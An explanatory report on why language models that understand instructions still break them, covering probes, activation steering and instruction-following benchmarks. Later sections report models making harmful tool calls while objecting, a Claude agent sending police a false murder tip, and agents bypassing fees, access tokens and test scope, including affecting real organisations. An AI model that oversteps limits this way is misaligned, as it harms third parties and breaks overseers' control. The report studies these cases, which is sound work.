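# Why language models that understand an instruction still fail to carry it out

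## What does it mean to understand an instruction and not carry it out?

A request to a language model usually combines a task, such as explaining a procedure, with instructions about the reply, such as its format, its length, or a word to leave out. Models sometimes do the task but break an instruction, even when they can repeat the instruction correctly or point out that a reply violates it. Researchers use the terms "knowing-doing gap" and "knowledge-action gap" for this difference between what a model understands, according to tests, and what it does.

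*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) includes a small example. The researchers asked a model for the steps to document a "GM" in SAP, a business software package, and added, "Do not use the word step." The model wrote a guide whose closing line began "By following these steps, you can create". They then ran the same prompt while subtracting a pattern associated with including the word from the model's internal numbers, and the closing line began "By following this comprehensive guide".

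The reply in the example contains "steps", not "step", so researchers can disagree about whether it breaks the instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) counts a violation only where the exact word appears, and would let the reply pass. Stolfo and colleagues count it as a failure, and whoever typed the request would probably agree. Compliance means that the reply does what the instruction asks, and every figure for compliance depends on who or what does the checking.

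*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with 25 kinds of instruction, such as avoiding certain words, keeping to a word count or using no commas. A program checks each reply, so no person or second model has to judge it. GPT-4 already followed every instruction in 77% of the prompts in 2023, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) pairs IFEval with IFBench, a newer and harder test with 58 kinds of constraint.

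### What happens inside the model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at each successive layer. Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that Rana studied, has 28 layers. The activations for one token at one layer form a vector, h.

Each layer revises h with two operations. A feed-forward network works on the token's own vector, and attention brings in information from earlier tokens, weighting some more than others. Because only attention carries information from one token to another, the instruction "Do not use the word step" must act through attention to affect a sentence that the model writes two hundred words later.

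After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A ban on a word therefore has to lower that word's probability, at every point where the word would come naturally, far enough that the model picks something else.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives the usual account of where the tendency to obey comes from. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, sometimes adding feedback from people. This later stage, called instruction tuning, also leaves the model with default behaviour, which is what it does when nothing in the prompt asks for anything else. Instructions often ask the model to depart from that default.

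Researchers have two main tools for working with activations. One is the probe, a simple classifier that reads a single piece of information from h. A typical probe computes

f(h) = σ(w·h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. To find out how good the probe is, researchers often report its AUROC. Take one example at random that has the property and one that lacks it: the AUROC is the probability that the probe gives the higher score to the one that has it. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.0.

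In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the activations of four models to predict whether the reply would comply with the instruction. They took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On new tasks with familiar kinds of instruction, the AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.88. On kinds of instruction that were not in the probe's training data, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. The probe predicts whether the model will follow the instruction, and a model could understand the instruction perfectly well whether or not it does so.

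The other tool is steering, which changes the activations instead of reading them:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is a direction in the space of activations, α sets the strength of the change, and h' is what the next layer receives. In the "step" example, v is a direction for including the word, and α is negative. Stolfo and colleagues computed v by comparing prompts with and without a request for the word. A large enough α of either sign will ruin the text.

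### Three tests of understanding

The successful second run does not show whether the model in the "step" example understood the ban, because subtracting a pattern could remove a word from the output even if the ban had never registered. Independent evidence of understanding is necessary. Researchers look for it in three ways, which measure different things: they ask the model to restate the instruction, ask it to judge whether a given text obeys the instruction, or train a probe to read the instruction from the activations.

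Restating an instruction is the weakest test of understanding, because a model can simply copy it from the prompt. Explaining it in other words is harder, but a model can explain something well and still have very little ability to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but when they had to classify, produce or edit examples, every model made errors at high rates on concepts it had just defined correctly. The tests used concepts rather than instructions, but deciding whether an example fits a concept is much like deciding whether a text obeys a rule, so a model can restate an instruction correctly and still misjudge whether a text follows it.

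Asking a model to judge whether instructions conflict or a reply breaks one is a better test of understanding, and models can pass it while still failing to comply themselves. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) gave the model Gemma-4-31B a standing instruction to respond only in English. After some ordinary conversation, a user message asked it to rewrite its previous response in French. The standing instruction outranks the user's message, so Gemma should have replied in English. It did so in 61.7% of cases with one exchange in between, but never with eight. Yet when asked whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it answered almost perfectly however many exchanges came in between. It did equally well when shown its own reply and asked whether that reply had broken an instruction.

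This is a very clear demonstration of the gap, with two caveats. Gemma had a newer instruction to write French, so it was following an instruction, but from the wrong party. The question also prompts the model to look for a conflict, so the near-perfect answers show that it can find and apply the rule when asked to look. They don't show whether the rule played any part in the computation while the model was writing French.

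A probe seems to resolve that last point, because it reads the activations during the run itself. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" and added "Do not mention white bear". They kept only the replies that didn't mention the forbidden concept. Their probes recognised the concepts well, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.92 depending on which tokens' activations they used, and the forbidden concept remained easy to detect. At the layer with the largest effect, averaged over all tokens, the probe's mean score was 0.79 under the ban, against 0.16 for prompts that left the concept out.

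At that same layer, the mean score was 0.76 for prompts that told the model to *include* the white bear. The probe scores a ban and a request nearly alike, so it detects the topic of the instruction but not the "do not". A model could pass this test even if its internal state were the same whether it was told to mention bears or avoid them. All the replies behind the 0.79 were also compliant. Since a readable trace is present even when the model follows the instruction, finding one in a failed reply does not explain the failure.

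### Four ways to fail

A model may break an instruction because the instruction left no usable trace in its activations, because the trace had no effect on the output, because something else outweighed that effect, or because the model lacks the skill the instruction calls for. These failures look the same from outside, but only those where the trace had no effect or was outweighed belong to the gap between understanding and acting. A model with no usable trace did not understand the instruction, and one without the skill would have failed even if it did.

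The clearest case of a missing, or at least faint, trace comes from robotics. World action models predict a robot's next movements together with what its camera will see. If the camera image alone nearly determines the right movement, a model can do well in training while ignoring the instruction. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) compares such models with others whose training included matched demonstrations, in which the same scene with a red and a green cup appears once with an instruction to grasp the red cup and once with an instruction to grasp the green one. The models trained on matched demonstrations followed instructions better, and probes could read the requested target from their activations more accurately and in more places. Training that directly strengthened this readable trace also improved compliance.

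For chat models, the nearest evidence is indirect. Kariyappa and Suh examined the reasoning that models write before they reply, and sorted failures by the first stage that went wrong. A model may omit or misstate the instruction in its reasoning, mention all the instructions but resolve a conflict between them wrongly, or reason correctly and still break the instruction in its reply. On rules about format and wording, omissions made up a growing share of failures by Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B as the distance between instruction and reply grew. An instruction that is absent from the written reasoning may still be present in the model's activations.

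Lack of skill is easiest to see with counting. A model writes token by token and has no tally of words to consult, so an instruction to write an exact number of words is harder for it to follow than an instruction to write in lower case. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a workaround. When an instruction required matching word counts, some models wrote a sentence and then repeated it in reverse order, which guarantees a match. About 19% of the replies that passed this check used the trick, and for Llama 405B the share was 83%. These models evidently understood the instruction and acted on it, but most likely could not compose two different sentences of equal length.

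The same study finds that all 15 models it covers stop complying reliably beyond five or six simultaneous constraints, and that the decline is roughly multiplicative. If a model follows each of six instructions 90% of the time and the failures are independent, it follows all six only 53% of the time. A failure on a long list is therefore poor evidence that the model misunderstood any item on it.

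The remaining two kinds of failure make up the gap. The best example of a trace without effect concerns a requirement that the prompt implies but does not state. When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, many models answer "walk", although the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, collected 100 scenarios of this type and trained probes to tell prompts in which the hidden requirement applies from versions in which it does not. The probes were right 88% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 94.5% for Qwen3-14B.

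They then used activation patching to test whether this information could change the answer. They ran each model on a prompt that stated the requirement outright, copied the activation at the last token from one layer, and pasted it into a run on the prompt that only implied the requirement. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 590 on average. In GPT-OSS-20B, it multiplied them by only 0.93, so the model's answer did not depend on the information at that layer, even though it was readable there.

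Li and colleagues copied only one activation at one layer, and they point out that a broader transplant might succeed where theirs failed. GPT-OSS-20B can use the requirement in some form, because its accuracy rises from 76.5% to 94.1% when the prompt states it in a sentence. The requirement they tested was also implied, so the result may not apply to written instructions. The experiment does show that probe accuracy doesn't always indicate influence on the answer, since two models with similar probe results responded very differently to the same intervention.

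Rana's experiments show that an instruction can influence a model without being strong enough to make it comply. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts with one natural single-word answer, such as the capital of France, and forbade that word. For each prompt, Rana measured the probability of the word without the ban, P₀, and with it, P₁. Violations rose with P₀, from 5% of replies where it was below 0.2 to 44% where it was at least 0.8.

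On 624 prompts, the model's most likely answer still contained the forbidden word. In 39.9% of these, the ban had lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, so the instruction clearly had an effect, but the model's tendency to give the obvious answer was stronger. In another 32.9%, the probability fell by 0.1 or less. Some of these may be traces without effect, but Rana did not probe for the instruction, so a missing trace would explain them equally well. The remaining 27.2% are hard to classify because the ban raised the word's probability, which means the instruction had the opposite of its intended effect.

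Habits from training can pull a model away from an instruction, just as facts about France can. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on instructions that conflict with the conventions of instruction tuning, and gives a ban on bullet points as an example that models frequently break. The habit may outweigh the instruction here too, but test scores cannot confirm this, because a model that never registered the ban would produce the same bullet points.

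## How often do models break instructions they can restate?

Leading models now rarely fail on short prompts with one or two simple instructions. Scores on the IFEval benchmark have risen close to the maximum since 2023. Researchers have responded with harder tests, on which even strong models often fail. But a low score alone does not show a gap between understanding and acting, because the model may just lack the skill the task requires.

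### Scores on harder tests

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, tested 14 models on conversations in which instructions pile up. A simulated user makes a request, the conversation runs for several more messages, and new instructions arrive along the way and stay in force. The model under test receives the conversation with the earlier replies already in place and writes only the last one. The score for a task with k instructions is

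pass = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

where each v is 1 if the reply satisfies that instruction and 0 if it does not. A single miss fails the whole task.

One part of the test, in which programs check the replies, has 1,245 tasks with one to three instructions each, spread over four to ten user messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 48.4% of the tasks, and the average for all 14 models was 25.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from early 2026, and Google has since released stronger models. The closed models reasoned before replying and most of the open ones did not, so the scores don't compare the two groups fairly.

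The instructions in this part come from IFBench, and many require exact control over wording, such as putting a keyword at a certain position or using it a set number of times. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that built IFBench, says that a model "can understand the topic and still get it wrong", though understanding a topic is different from understanding an instruction. The models satisfied only 37.5% of these instructions, even when the instructions were taken one at a time, and many of the failures are probably due to a lack of skill.

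To make sure every task was possible, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 attempt each one up to eight times, and kept only tasks where at least one attempt satisfied every instruction. This screens out contradictory instructions, but it doesn't show that the other models had the skill to do the tasks, and one success in eight attempts may be luck.

The other part of the test is more informative about the gap. Its 1,471 tasks include instructions such as staying in the persona of a tour guide, with a median of six requirements per task, and judge models check most of the requirements. The 14 models satisfied 90.6% of the individual requirements, but the best of them on whole tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, met every requirement in 76.5% of tasks. It failed almost a quarter of the tasks even though it had produced at least one fully compliant reply to each while Xu and colleagues were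 building the test.

Some of that quarter is an artefact of the method. Selecting tasks by their best attempt lets in lucky successes that a model will not always repeat. Scores also depend on the judge. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 percentage points on average, and judges agreed only moderately on individual requirements (0.53 to 0.64 after Xu and colleagues corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, lack of skill is a poor explanation for why a model sometimes keeps a persona and sometimes drops it.

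On the tasks that programs check, the average pass rate fell from 33.4% with one instruction to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The success rate on each individual instruction stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%, so the pass rate fell because there were more instructions to miss, not because the extra ones made the others harder. If every instruction had the same 37.5% chance of success and failures were independent, only about 5% of replies would satisfy three. The actual rate of 12.5% is higher, probably because some instructions are much easier than others and some models are much better.

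Models satisfied an instruction from the opening message as often as one that arrived just before the final reply, and longer conversations did no measurable harm, so forgetting does not explain these results. They seem to contradict Kariyappa and Suh's finding that Gemma-4-31B stopped obeying its English-only rule altogether after eight exchanges. But a user message in that experiment asked for French, whereas Xu and colleagues kept their simulated user from making formatting requests that could contradict an instruction. Distance may do little damage over ten messages unless something competes with the instruction, in which case it may do a great deal.

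*SEQUOR* (2026) consists of 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. Xu and colleagues report that accuracy falls as the conversation grows, and that it falls most when users keep adding constraints.

### Explaining a rule and applying it

None of these scores includes a check that the model understood what it failed to do. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* includes one, and argues that a correct explanation may be weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to every text that fits the concept under that interpretation and 0 to every other text. The correct interpretation is f*. A small set of questions S is a "keystone" if every human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere.

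Exams work for people because human misunderstandings are few and predictable. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way each time, and asking for a definition will expose the mistake. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can answer every exam question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. This is called "Potemkin understanding".

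The researchers treated a correct definition as evidence that a model understood a concept, and tested 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. After defining a concept correctly, the seven models failed 40% of the time on each of two tasks, writing an example under given constraints and editing one. When classifying examples, they gave wrong answers to about 27% of the yes-or-no questions. The published error rate for this task is 0.55 because it is scaled so that 1 represents guessing. When the researchers also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with understanding, its later answers were only modestly better.

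Writing an example comes closest to following an instruction, since "write a stanza that rhymes ABAB" is an ordinary request. GPT-4o explained that rhyme scheme correctly, wrote words that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, recognised that they didn't. The model had some of the relevant knowledge, since it could judge the result, but it may have lacked the skill of finding a rhyme that also fits the poem.

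A second experiment measured how often models contradict themselves. The researchers prompted nine models to write either a true or a false example of a concept, then showed each model its own text in a separate conversation and asked whether it was a true example. GPT-4o's judgment conflicted with the kind of example it had been asked to write in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini's in under 2% (both figures are converted from the study's scale). A conflict doesn't show which step went wrong. The model may have written the wrong kind of example despite being able to tell the two apart, or it may have written the right kind and then misjudged it.

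o3-mini did not do as well on a third test, in which models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, answered these, and graded the answers. They also had to grade deliberately flawed answers. Here o3-mini's grades were wrong, by the study's criterion, about 33% of the time, slightly above the average of 31%. So even within one study, a model can look consistent on one set of concepts and inconsistent on another. All the models are from early 2025 or before, and the rates are a poor guide to current ones.

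### Objecting in words and acting anyway

Refusals are a better place to look for the gap, because declining to act takes no special skill. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models 21 tools, which are functions a model can trigger by writing a structured command, and made 108 workplace requests that were plainly wrong, such as setting a hiring filter to show only male candidates. The requests came in five languages, with or without added social pressure, and under two system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation. The "ethical" prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, and the neutral prompt left this out.

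The full design had 194,400 runs. In 16,822 of them the model made a substantive call, using a tool that can do more than look something up and supplying at least one meaningful setting. A judge model read the final text and the calls together and classified 86.19% of these cases as plain compliance with the harmful request. In another 8.57%, it judged that the model refused or objected in words but made the harmful call anyway. In one such case, Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal. In most of the remaining cases, the model redirected the request, for example by reporting it to a compliance officer.

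The 8.57% amounts to about 1,440 cases, or fewer than one in a hundred of all runs, and they are very unevenly distributed across models. Llama-4-Scout objected and acted in 137 of its 272 cases with a substantive call, or 50.37%. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 37.55% of 1,603 cases, so this one small model accounts for about 40% of the total. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of the legitimate tasks that Bonás and colleagues set as a control, so an inability to use the tools is unlikely to explain its result.

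The exact frequency is uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand and agreed with only two thirds of the judge model's "objecting and acting" labels. Adjusting for the judge's errors gives an estimate of 12.89%, with a range of about 5% to 24%. When three judge models labelled the same 607 responses, the share ranged from 6.92% to 8.73%, so the phenomenon doesn't depend on one judge. When Bonás and colleagues replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69.26% of those that came with an objection changed something in the company's records.

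It is less clear how many of these cases involve a broken instruction. Harmful calls occurred in 2.76% of runs under the ethical prompt and 13.64% under the neutral one, so about five in six came from runs in which no written instruction forbade them. In those runs, the model followed the user's instruction while objecting to it. Only the cases under the ethical prompt show a model breaking a rule it had been given. Also, the judge read the model's final text, which can come after the tool call, and an objection written afterwards is not evidence that the model had recognized the problem before it acted.

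Bonás and colleagues also found that, under the ethical prompt, Llama-3.1-8B took harmful action in 1.23% of English runs but 40.22% of Hindi runs. The model may not have understood the Hindi prompt well enough, in which case these failures aren't examples of a model breaking an instruction it understood. Translation errors may also explain the difference, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requests and nobody systematically reviewed the translations.

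### Agents that work around restrictions

Claude Haiku 4.5 made no substantive call in any of its 6,480 runs on *Lumen-bench*, yet in July 2026 it sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It was working as an agent, carrying out a task over several steps with access to real websites. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and perform them. One page had a police tip form, where Haiku wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form.

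The wording of Haiku's instructions makes it unclear whether the false murder tip was as flagrant a breach as it looks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Whether a false murder tip counts as "destructive" is a matter of judgement, and the model may never have applied that rule to the tip. Anthropic thinks Haiku was only producing sample content for the task. If so, the case is more an example of failing to apply a vague rule than of disobeying a clear one.

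Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the incidents it reports into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Bot Mutiny describes one case in which Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Most of the incidents follow a pattern Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't finish the task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

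The task appears to have outweighed the restriction, but behaviour alone cannot show whether the model recognised that it should stop. A fee or a technical limit is not an instruction in the prompt, so the model has to infer that it should stop there, much as it has to infer that the car must come along to the car wash. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) describes a separate incident that is closer to a broken instruction, in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

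In 2025, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, described models that took a shortcut on a task and, when asked afterwards, said it was not what the user had wanted. Their answers rule out the explanation that they couldn't understand what the user meant. They don't establish that the models considered the user's wishes while taking the shortcut, because the later question drew attention to those wishes, just as a question about conflicting instructions drew Gemma's attention to the conflict.

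Evidence from during the task is harder to find, but some comes from cybersecurity exercises. After incidents in which models attacked real systems, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation and let Mythos 5 continue from there. Mythos 5 acknowledged during the run that there was a greater possibility of real harm, but it still took offensive actions. It was also still trying to solve the exercise it had been given, so an instruction gave it a reason to continue.

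In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, and affected real people and organisations. This rate applies to a model that has been asked to break into something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

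### What has improved in newer models

Failures on simple, isolated instructions have shrunk the most, as the scores on IFEval show. Harmful tool calls have also become much rarer. *Lumen-bench* includes two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, each of which went through the same 6,480 runs:

| Older model | Substantive calls | With objection | Newer model | Substantive calls | With objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
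| Qwen3-8B | 2,798 | 3.90% | Qwen3.5-9B | 171 | 2.92% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,246 | 8.95% | Qwen3.5-27B | 24 | 16.67% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,166 | 1.46% | Qwen3.5-397B | 22 | 13.64% |

The number of calls fell by more than 90% in every pair. The share that came with an objection rose in two of the three pairs, but those higher shares represent only four cases and three cases. Newer Qwen models act on plainly harmful requests far less often, but there are too few cases to tell whether they are any more consistent when they do act.

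Models have improved much less at satisfying several instructions at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely beat Sonnet 4.5 on the tasks checked by programs. With a single instruction, pass rates for the Claude and open models ranged from 16.4% to 40.7%. With three, stronger and weaker models alike kept only about a third of their single-instruction rate, while the two Gemini models kept about half.

There is no comparable series of scores for agents, but the incidents involve Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and a more capable model can find workarounds that a weaker one would miss. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic acknowledged that alignment training alone is not yet enough to prevent such incidents, and it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

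## When does changing a model's activations work better than telling it what to do?

Changing a model's activations, called steering, might get it to follow an instruction that it understands and has the skill to follow but doesn't carry out from the prompt alone. Steering usually increases compliance when the instruction is also in the prompt. On its own, it usually does worse than the written instruction, though it sometimes does better on broad personality traits and simple format rules. Researchers have tested this mainly on small open models, because steering requires access to the activations. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones follow simple instructions better, so steering has less to improve.

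### Building a steering vector

Stolfo and colleagues start with pairs of prompts that differ only in the instruction. One prompt might be "List some facts about Lionel Messi", while its partner also asks for the answer in JSON, a structured data format. They run the model on both prompts and record the activation at the last token of each, at a chosen layer. Let hᵢ be the activation for the plain prompt in pair i, and hᵢ⁺ the activation for the prompt with the instruction. The average difference over N pairs is

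v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ)

Averaging over many topics cancels most of what is specific to Messi or any other subject, and leaves what the instruction adds. Dividing v by its length gives a direction of length 1:

u = v / ‖v‖

The next step is to choose the strength. The dot product h·u measures how far an activation extends in the direction u. Let z̄ be the average of hᵢ⁺·u, which is the usual value when the instruction is in the prompt. For each token of a new text, Stolfo and colleagues add exactly enough of u to reach that value, so the strength is

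α = z̄ − h·u

They do this at a single layer, for every token. For length and word instructions they also try other strengths.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the instruction moves one activation from (1, 1) to (3, 5) and another from (3, 1) to (7, 5). The differences are (2, 4) and (4, 4), so their average is v = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The dot products of u with the two activations after the instruction are 5.8 and 8.2, so their average is z̄ = 7.

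If a new token has the activation (2, 1), its dot product with u is 2, so α = 5 and the steered activation is (5, 5). Steering gives every token the same value along u, which is 7 here, so a token already at 7 would not change and one at 9 would move back by 2.

In a chat model, the last token of the prompt is usually a marker that opens the model's turn, so the activation there comes after the whole request and just before the reply. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) supports taking the steering vector from this point. It compares vectors from different sources in three models, using the same intervention each time, and finds that the strongest come from points where the model is about to produce the behaviour, not from points where the behaviour only appears in the text.

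Stolfo and colleagues chose which layer to steer by trying several on separate prompts and keeping the one where the model followed the instruction most often. They ruled out any layer where steering made the model repeat itself. To detect repetition, they checked whether GPT-2, a small older model, could predict the text almost perfectly. If no layer improved compliance, they left the model unsteered.

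### Format and length

The first test used 163 IFEval prompts with instructions about format, such as writing in lower case, avoiding commas or answering in a particular language. Stolfo and colleagues removed the instruction from each prompt and tried to produce the format by steering alone. Without steering, about 10% of replies complied by accident, since a reply can easily contain no commas. Steering raised this to about 30% in Phi-3, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and to 14% in Mistral-7B.

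The written instruction alone achieved between 60% and 90% compliance, so the vector was a poor substitute. Using both noticeably raised compliance in two of the four models. Steering Phi-3 for two instructions at once, each at its own layer, also improved compliance with both.

Letter case was an exception. In Phi-3 and Gemma-2-2B, steering alone produced replies entirely in capitals or lower case more often than the written instruction did. A rule about case applies to every word in the same way, which probably makes it well suited to steering in a fixed direction.

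Researchers built a vector to control length from requests such as "Be concise" and varied its strength. Phi-3's plot for a film about dreams and superpowers was 324 words long without steering, 81 words at a strength of 20, and one 23-word sentence at 40. The researchers also gave Phi-3 200 requests with a limit of one, two, three, four or five sentences. Adding the vector at a strength of 20 significantly improved compliance with every limit.

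The vector came from general requests to be brief, so it contained no information about the limit. The number was in the prompt, and the vector made a short enough reply more likely. A brief reply satisfies "at most five sentences" even if the number five has no effect on it. For exact lengths, which are a harder test, Stolfo and colleagues built a separate vector for each number of sentences. Compliance improved significantly for four of the five numbers.

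The researchers also checked whether steering made the replies worse. For each request, GPT-4o wrote up to five yes-or-no questions about the quality of an answer, then applied them to the model's replies. On average, steering reduced quality slightly, about as much as adding a written instruction did.

A few failures were much worse than the average suggests. When steered to write in capitals, Phi-3 produced a story that repeatedly called a character's redemption a miracle, then a teaching, then a miracle again. Every letter was a capital, so the program that checks compliance would pass it. Researchers call this oversteering, which *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes as emphasising the instruction so strongly that the text suffers.

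### Why a ban can promote the banned word

For instructions about particular words, Stolfo and colleagues built a vector for each word from only 20 prompts on unrelated topics. Adding the vector for "include this word" made Phi-3 and Gemma-2-2B use the word more often. But when they built a vector the same way from instructions banning a word, such as "ensure the word does not appear in the answer", adding it could make the banned word *more* likely.

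Researchers calculated which tokens each vector promotes. The vector for a ban on "fish" promoted "fish", "Fish" and "marine", and the one for a ban on "Europe" promoted "Europe" and "European". Format vectors also promoted associated topics. The vector for replying in Urdu promoted "Islam" and "Pakistan", although the vector for JSON promoted an opening brace, which is part of the format.

The likely cause is the comparison between the two prompts. "Do not use the word fish" adds a prohibition to the plain prompt, but it also adds a mention of fish, and the average difference contains both:

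v(ban) ≈ topic of fish + prohibition

If the topic influences the next word more than the prohibition does, adding this vector pushes the model towards mentioning fish. This fits Ramnauth and Scassellati's finding that a probe scored a forbidden white bear almost as highly as a requested one. A request to *include* fish contains the topic without the prohibition, so subtracting its vector pushes the model away from mentioning fish.

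Subtraction worked whether or not the prompt contained the ban, and it gave higher compliance than adding the ban's own vector. On Phi-3, subtracting more removed the word more reliably but gradually lowered the quality of the reply. The original problem did not affect every word. For example, the vector for a ban on "adult" promoted "youth" and "children", and the vector for a ban on "hypothesis" promoted "instead".

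The successful run in the "step" example therefore reversed the effect of a different instruction rather than strengthening the model's own response to the ban. Steering can succeed where a written ban fails, even if strengthening the ban's effect on the activations would have made things worse.

### Letting the strength vary between tokens

A written instruction also changes activations, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how. They let a model write a reply with an instruction in the prompt, then ran the same reply through the model without the instruction. For each token i, the effect of the instruction is the difference

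Δᵢ = hᵢ(with instruction) − hᵢ(without instruction)

The size of this difference varied greatly from token to token. When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to be sycophantic (to flatter and agree with the user), the difference was large at the boundaries between sentences and at points where the reply could turn flattering or not, but close to zero at many other tokens. Stolfo and colleagues' method instead brings every token to the same value along u.

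Heyman and Vandeputte built a steering method whose strength depends on the token:

h' = h + α λ(h) u

λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

The function λ resembles a probe, but its output sets how much of u the method adds. If w·h + b is 2 at the start of a sentence and −1 in the middle of a word, the method adds 2αu at the first point and nothing at the second.

The parameters w, b and u are learned from replies that the model wrote with the instruction in its prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte discarded replies that broke the instruction, as well as incoherent ones when enough others remained. Stolfo and colleagues did not check whether the model complied when they averaged its activations, and they acknowledge that including failures may have weakened their vectors.

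The table compares the two methods with the written instruction on IFEval's format prompts. The token-specific method here acts at a single layer. Stolfo and colleagues published the figures for the average-difference vector.

| Compliance (%) | Phi-3 | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Average-difference vector alone | 30.1 | 30.1 | 14.1 | 28.9 |
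| Token-specific steering alone | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Instruction alone | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Instruction and average-difference vector | 78.6 | 76.1 | 63.7 | 86.6 |
| Instruction and token-specific steering | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

Token-specific steering alone does worse than the instruction alone in three models and less than a percentage point better in Mistral-7B. Combining the two does better than the instruction alone in all four models, by 7.4 to 23.7 percentage points. In Mistral-7B, the combination eliminates more than half of the failures. Steering along one direction at one layer is unlikely to teach a model a new skill, so most of those failures were probably not due to a lack of skill.

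Adding steering to the instruction made replies less coherent in every model, as rated by a judge model on a scale from 0 to 100. The rating fell by 0.2 points in Gemma-2-9B, 2.4 in Phi-3, 4.1 in Gemma-2-2B and 6.0 in Mistral-7B, which also had the largest gain in compliance. Steering alone gave more coherent replies than the instruction alone, but this may be partly because some replies ignored the format and were easier to write.

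Heyman and Vandeputte also trained a version that adds the same push at every token. With this push alone, compliance was 11.6% in Phi-3, no better than with no intervention. When the prompt also included the instruction, the push raised compliance from 72.5% to 78.9% in Phi-3 and from 61.8% to 77.6% in Mistral-7B. A push too weak to produce the behaviour by itself can still help an instruction that already has some effect. We would expect this if many failures happen because something else narrowly outweighs the instruction.

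The comparison is unfair to prompting in one respect, because the steering method can learn from hundreds of examples of each type of instruction, while the prompt contains the instruction only once. A clearer or repeated instruction might produce some of the same gain, but Heyman and Vandeputte did not test this on IFEval.

Steering also doesn't have to work in the same way as the instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte tried two training objectives. The first was to match the activations that the instruction produces, and the second was to make compliant replies more likely by any means. The second gave the results in the table. The first did much worse, scoring 29.3% with steering alone in Phi-3, compared with 62.8% for the second.

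For several types of instruction, training barely reduced the mismatch in activations, which suggests that no single direction can reproduce the instruction's effect. The steering that improved compliance most on these prompts therefore did not closely match that effect.

### Instructions with variable content

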